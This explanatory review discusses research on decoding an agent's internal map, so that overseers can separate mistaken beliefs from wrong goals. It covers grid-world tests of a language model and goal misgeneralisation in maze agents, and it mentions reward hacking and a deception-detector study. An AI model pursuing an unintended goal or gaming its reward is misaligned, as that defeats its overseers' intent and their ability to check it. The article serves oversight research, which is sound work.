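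## What can a map reveal about what an agent has learned?

Suppose an agent in the U-shaped corridor starts at B with instructions to reach G, but walks to A, a dead end, and gets no further. It may have the right goal but mistakenly believe that the wall cell between A and G is open. Or it may have learned to head for A whatever goal it receives. Showing the agent the wall could correct a mistaken belief, but changing what it aims for requires changing its training. An overseer who could read the agent's map could check whether it shows that cell as open.

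Behaviour alone often doesn't show why an agent acted as it did. We predict a dog's behaviour from what it wants and what it has seen, and we usually have a good idea of both. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that with language models we are often unsure of both beliefs and goals, so many combinations fit the same actions. A reliable map would show what the agent believes, leaving only its goals to infer.

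### Judging moves by the decoded map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* applied this idea to GPT-OSS-20B, a general-purpose, open-weight language model from OpenAI that did not come from goal-conditioned training in a maze. The model received a grid drawn in text, with the goal marked, and instructions to reach it in as few steps as possible. It saw the whole current grid before every move, so it did not have to remember the layout.

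The researchers trained decoders on the model's activations at the last three prompt tokens, before the model began to reason. A decoder also received a cell's coordinates and had to label the cell as agent, goal, wall or open space. Repeating this for every cell produced a complete map.

A nonlinear decoder labelled about 70% of cells correctly, with a peak of 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a linear decoder on grids of that size. The nonlinear decoder rarely missed the agent or the goal, but it often gave neighbouring cells the same label. When the researchers took only the most probable cell for the agent and for the goal, the average error stayed below two cells even on 15 × 15 grids. An error of two cells is small on an open floor, but in the corridor it could move the goal from G to A, six steps away by route. The decoded walls were less accurate than the agent and goal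 positions.

After the model had reasoned about its move, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of a separate decoder that predicted the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The researchers suggest that reasoning reorganises the activations, shifting what they encode from the surroundings towards the choice of action.

They then computed the best moves on the true grid and on the decoded map, and compared both with the agent's moves. On average, 86.9% of the agent's moves were optimal on the true grid and 82.5% were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that inaccurate representations, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial fraction of the failures.

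But the decoded map also makes many correct moves look wrong. The study's percentages imply roughly the following for every 100 moves:

```
                                  7 × 7    15 × 15
optimal on both                     89        66
optimal only on the true grid        9        13
optimal only on the decoded map      1        13
optimal on neither                   1         8
```

On large grids, the decoded map explains about as many mistakes as it creates. On small ones, it creates many more than it explains.

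The 57.9% figure also needs a baseline. On an open grid, two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so even a badly wrong map would make some mistakes look sensible. The share ranged from 88.4% on grids with few walls to 37.4% in dense mazes with a single route to the goal. Repeating the analysis on maps with the agent and goal displaced by similar amounts in random directions would show how much of the 57.9% is due to chance.

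The researchers suspect that the decoded map does worse because choosing a single position for the agent and the goal hides the model's uncertainty. When they allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions, the maps accounted for more of the moves than the true grid did. But extra candidates also give each move more chances to count as optimal, so a fair comparison would use the same number of random nearby positions.

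Interventions gave little evidence that the model chooses moves using the information at the place where the decoder found it. The researchers replaced activations with those from a grid that had the agent or goal in a different position. Replacing them in one layer at a time never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in every layer at once did, but only at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the answer. Replacing so much is almost the same as giving the model a different grid.

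### When the belief is right and the move is wrong

An agent can also make mistakes when its map is accurate. In one variant of the task, the researchers left a key on the grid but removed the door it would have opened. The model still picked up the key on 17% of trips, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with its instructions. A decoded map could show that the model had located the key correctly, but not why it moved towards it.

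In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the same model on a fixed 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door. They distinguish a mistaken belief about the current state, a preference for the wrong outcome, and a failure to act on the agent's own beliefs and preferences. They decode beliefs from activations, as a probability for each state, and infer preferences from the agent's choices, as a value for each state.

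They then split the expected loss from a move into two parts:

- the *belief–action gap*, which is how much worse the move is than the best single move given the agent's uncertainty
- the *value of perfect information*, which is how much better the agent could do if it knew its state for certain

Suppose an agent in the corridor is heading for G and believes there is an 80% chance that it is at C and a 20% chance that it is at E. Each state's value is minus the number of steps to G. The best single move is right, with an expected value of −2.8, compared with −4.2 for moving up. If the agent moves up, the gap between the best move and its choice is 1.4. If it knew its state, the best expected value would rise to −2.6, so perfect information is worth 0.2.

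After reasoning, the average belief–action gap across 3,194 decisions fell from 0.467 to 0.268, while the value of perfect information rose from 0.214 to 0.314. The moves became more consistent with the decoded beliefs, but those beliefs became vaguer, so better knowledge of the state doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

These figures depend on how well the inferred values describe the agent's preferences. The values predicted only 29.2% of moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the two sets of values separately, so part of the change in the gap may come from the fit.

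In the clearest cases, which do not depend on the inferred values, the model chose to move in a direction that it correctly identified as blocked when queried separately. Okcu and colleagues give three such examples, which show that this can happen but not how often. They also recorded 682 occasions when the model's preferred move changed during its reasoning. At least one of its six reports about the current state changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on only 14 of those occasions.

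Changing the written reasoning had a much larger effect than changing activations. When the model was given reasoning copied from a different decision, it assigned a probability of about 60 to 67% to that decision's move and 13 to 17% to the move for the actual grid. Adding a vector associated with a particular move to the activations produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than adding a random vector of the same size.

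### The same map with a different goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When they placed it elsewhere, the agent ignored it and found its way to the corner. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. They contrast it with a failure of capability, where the agent no longer does anything sensible.

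A map would not have revealed whether the agent had learned to seek the corner or the cheese, because the same knowledge of the walls helps it reach either. Looking at the critic may not reveal the policy's goal either. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a platform game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end, and found that the policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

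Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for the goal inside one of these networks. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in a 5 × 5 region at the top right. In new mazes, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. A simple statistical model predicted which it would do in 82.4% of cases, while always guessing the cheese was right in 71.4%. The model used only three distances: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, and the straight-line distance and route length to the cheese from the point where the two routes split. The straight-line distance from that point still mattered after accounting for route length, so the agent's choice did not depend only on how far it would have to travel.

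Mini and colleagues also found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer marked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a grid of activations laid out like the maze. Replacing these channels' activations with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move where the routes split in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising a single activation often drew the agent to the matching part of the maze, but this failed for some locations, and moving the cheese itself worked better. The network must therefore also track the cheese in other ways.

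The interventions are better evidence about the agent's goal than a decoded floor plan would be, because they redirect the agent. But an agent can track the cheese without always pursuing it, as this one's trips to the corner show.

Researchers disagree about how far goals can be read from networks in general. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports training up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and finding that classifiers could not tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The paper attributes this failure to the fact that many different networks can realise the same goal. Reading activations while a network runs is an easier test. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that linear decoders recovered the current subgoal with about 50% accuracy from the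 deeper layers of a model trained on recordings of goal-directed behaviour.

More recent work tries to predict when training will produce the wrong goal, or to prevent it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare exceptions in the training mazes may not be enough to prevent it. Suppose the reward for a maze lies between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze out of 100. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average score may still produce that agent.

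Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a remedy based on *regret*, the difference between the agent's reward in a maze and the best possible reward there. An adversary chooses mazes where regret is high, so if the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. They prove that if an agent nearly minimises its worst-case regret, it must do nearly as well as possible in any mix of the available mazes. In their experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still produced the wrong goal. The approach also needs a reward that remains correct in the unusual mazes.

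Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's goals from its training history. They trained 108 agents to seek an object of a particular colour and shape, most of them with a second object in a later stage. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects. A single score for each object, fitted separately for each agent, correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the pairs left out of the fit. The agents had fairly consistent preferences, even between objects they had never had to choose between.

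Agents trained on one goal and then another kept some of their preference for features of the first. Brown and Young built a small model of how preferences change during training. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the preferences of agents with two. They trained each agent only once and used a single type of network. Even so, the results suggest that overseers could combine a decoded map with the agent's training history, which gives evidence about the goal that the map lacks.

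### Testing a map by its predictions

A decoded map is useful to an overseer if it forecasts what the agent will do, including its mistakes. In the corridor, four explanations of the agent at B predict these first moves:

```

goal G    goal D
true layout, goal as given                 down      down
false opening between A and G,
  goal as given                            up        down
true layout, always heads for A            up        up
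no map, steps to the open cell nearest
  the goal in a straight line              up        down
```

The trip to G rules out only the first explanation. A trip to D shows whether the agent always heads for A. To tell a false opening from the simple rule, we have to watch what the agent does at A. An agent with the false map tries to walk into the wall, while an agent following the rule turns back to B.

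The same reasoning suggests a test for any claimed map:

1. Train the decoder on some environments, then fix both the decoder and the assumed goal.
2. In new environments, decode the map before the agent moves and compute the best moves on it.
3. Make rival forecasts from the true layout, from a simple rule, and from maps decoded from an untrained network.
4. Compare the forecasts on moves where they disagree, counting correct moves as well as mistakes.

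By this standard, the evidence for the language model's map is weak. On average, the true layout fits the model's moves better than the decoded map, which does better at only one of six wall densities (90.0% against 88.9%). The true layout alone can't predict mistakes, so a fairer comparison would add an error rate that rises with the grid's size and density. To improve on that baseline, the decoded map would have to predict which mistake the agent makes, not just that mistakes are likely in a hard maze.

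The share of correctly labelled cells is a poor substitute for this test, as it was for the floor plans decoded from sighted agents. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) similarly found that, in world models used for planning, total error predicted planning success less well than errors in the parts of the state that decisions depend on.

The new tasks should include some where the agent's past behaviour does not show what it will do. An agent that has travelled only between A and D would take the same routes whether its map had a wall or an opening between A and G. A trip from B to G would distinguish the two maps. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves a general version of this limit for agents that act optimally on an internal causal model. In its example, a medical AI knows the effect of each treatment on its usual patients. Two internal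 models fit everything the AI has done, but they favour opposite treatments for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. The paper also shows that past behaviour can sometimes rule out certain actions in a new situation, which may be enough for a safety guarantee even if the agent's exact choice remains uncertain.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) also uses new tasks to test whether a model extends what it has learned as a true world model would. It cites earlier findings that some language models instead compute with something like "bags of heuristics". A decoder might extract a coherent map from these heuristics, but predictions based on the map should fail where the heuristics conflict with it.

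### Could overseers use an extracted model?

Richens and colleagues argue that extracting a model from an agent could help make AI safer. Several proposals for safe AI require an accurate model of the environment, so that overseers can check the consequences of a plan before an agent carries it out. Agents may become capable in domains that people cannot yet model, and overseers could then use a model extracted from the agent. By the extraction theorem, this model should become more accurate as the agent gets better at long sequences of goals. Richens and colleagues also expect problems such as reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in ways its designers did not intend, to become important in these long tasks.

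However, their method estimates how the environment really works, which helps overseers check a plan but does not reveal where the agent is mistaken. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure would recover the agent's own model if the agent acted almost optimally by that model. The language model that reported a wall and then walked into it would violate this assumption, at least when it did so.

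Scale is another obstacle. The grid with a key and a door has 142 valid states and four actions, so there are 568 combinations to check. Thirty independent yes-or-no facts about an office or a computer network would give more than a billion states. Overseers would have to decide which facts matter before extracting anything, and they might leave out the one the agent has wrong.

Many tasks also have no floor plan to compare with a decoded map. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) instead asks language-model agents yes-or-no questions, such as whether a key is in a box, and compares their answers with the true state. This works for any fact that can be put into a question, but an agent's answers may not match the information it acts on, as the reports about walls showed.

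*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) studies an agent trained by reward in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The researchers changed one detail of a state at a time and recorded how the critic's estimate of future reward changed. They found that the estimates reflected when a diamond can be collected and how food and water affect health, and concluded that the critic had formed a world model. These results show what the estimate depends on, but not that the critic predicts what any action does. The estimate can rise when the agent holds a useful tool simply because agents with that tool went on to earn more reward.

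The decoder may also supply some of the structure itself. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) therefore limits decoders to a simple set of functions chosen in advance. In the language-model grid study, however, only the more flexible decoder recovered much of the layout. In an 11 × 11 grid with a wall around the edge, that decoder could label the 40 edge cells, out of 121, from their coordinates alone.

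Untrained controls matter outside navigation too. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) tested linear decoders on a network trained to design molecules. The decoders predicted drug-likeness with a score of 0.586 from the trained network and 0.581 from an untrained copy, and the trained network's advantage was at most 0.036 on any property tested. Only the trained network could generate high-scoring molecules that chemists could make, so training had clearly changed it, but the decoders did not detect what it had learned.
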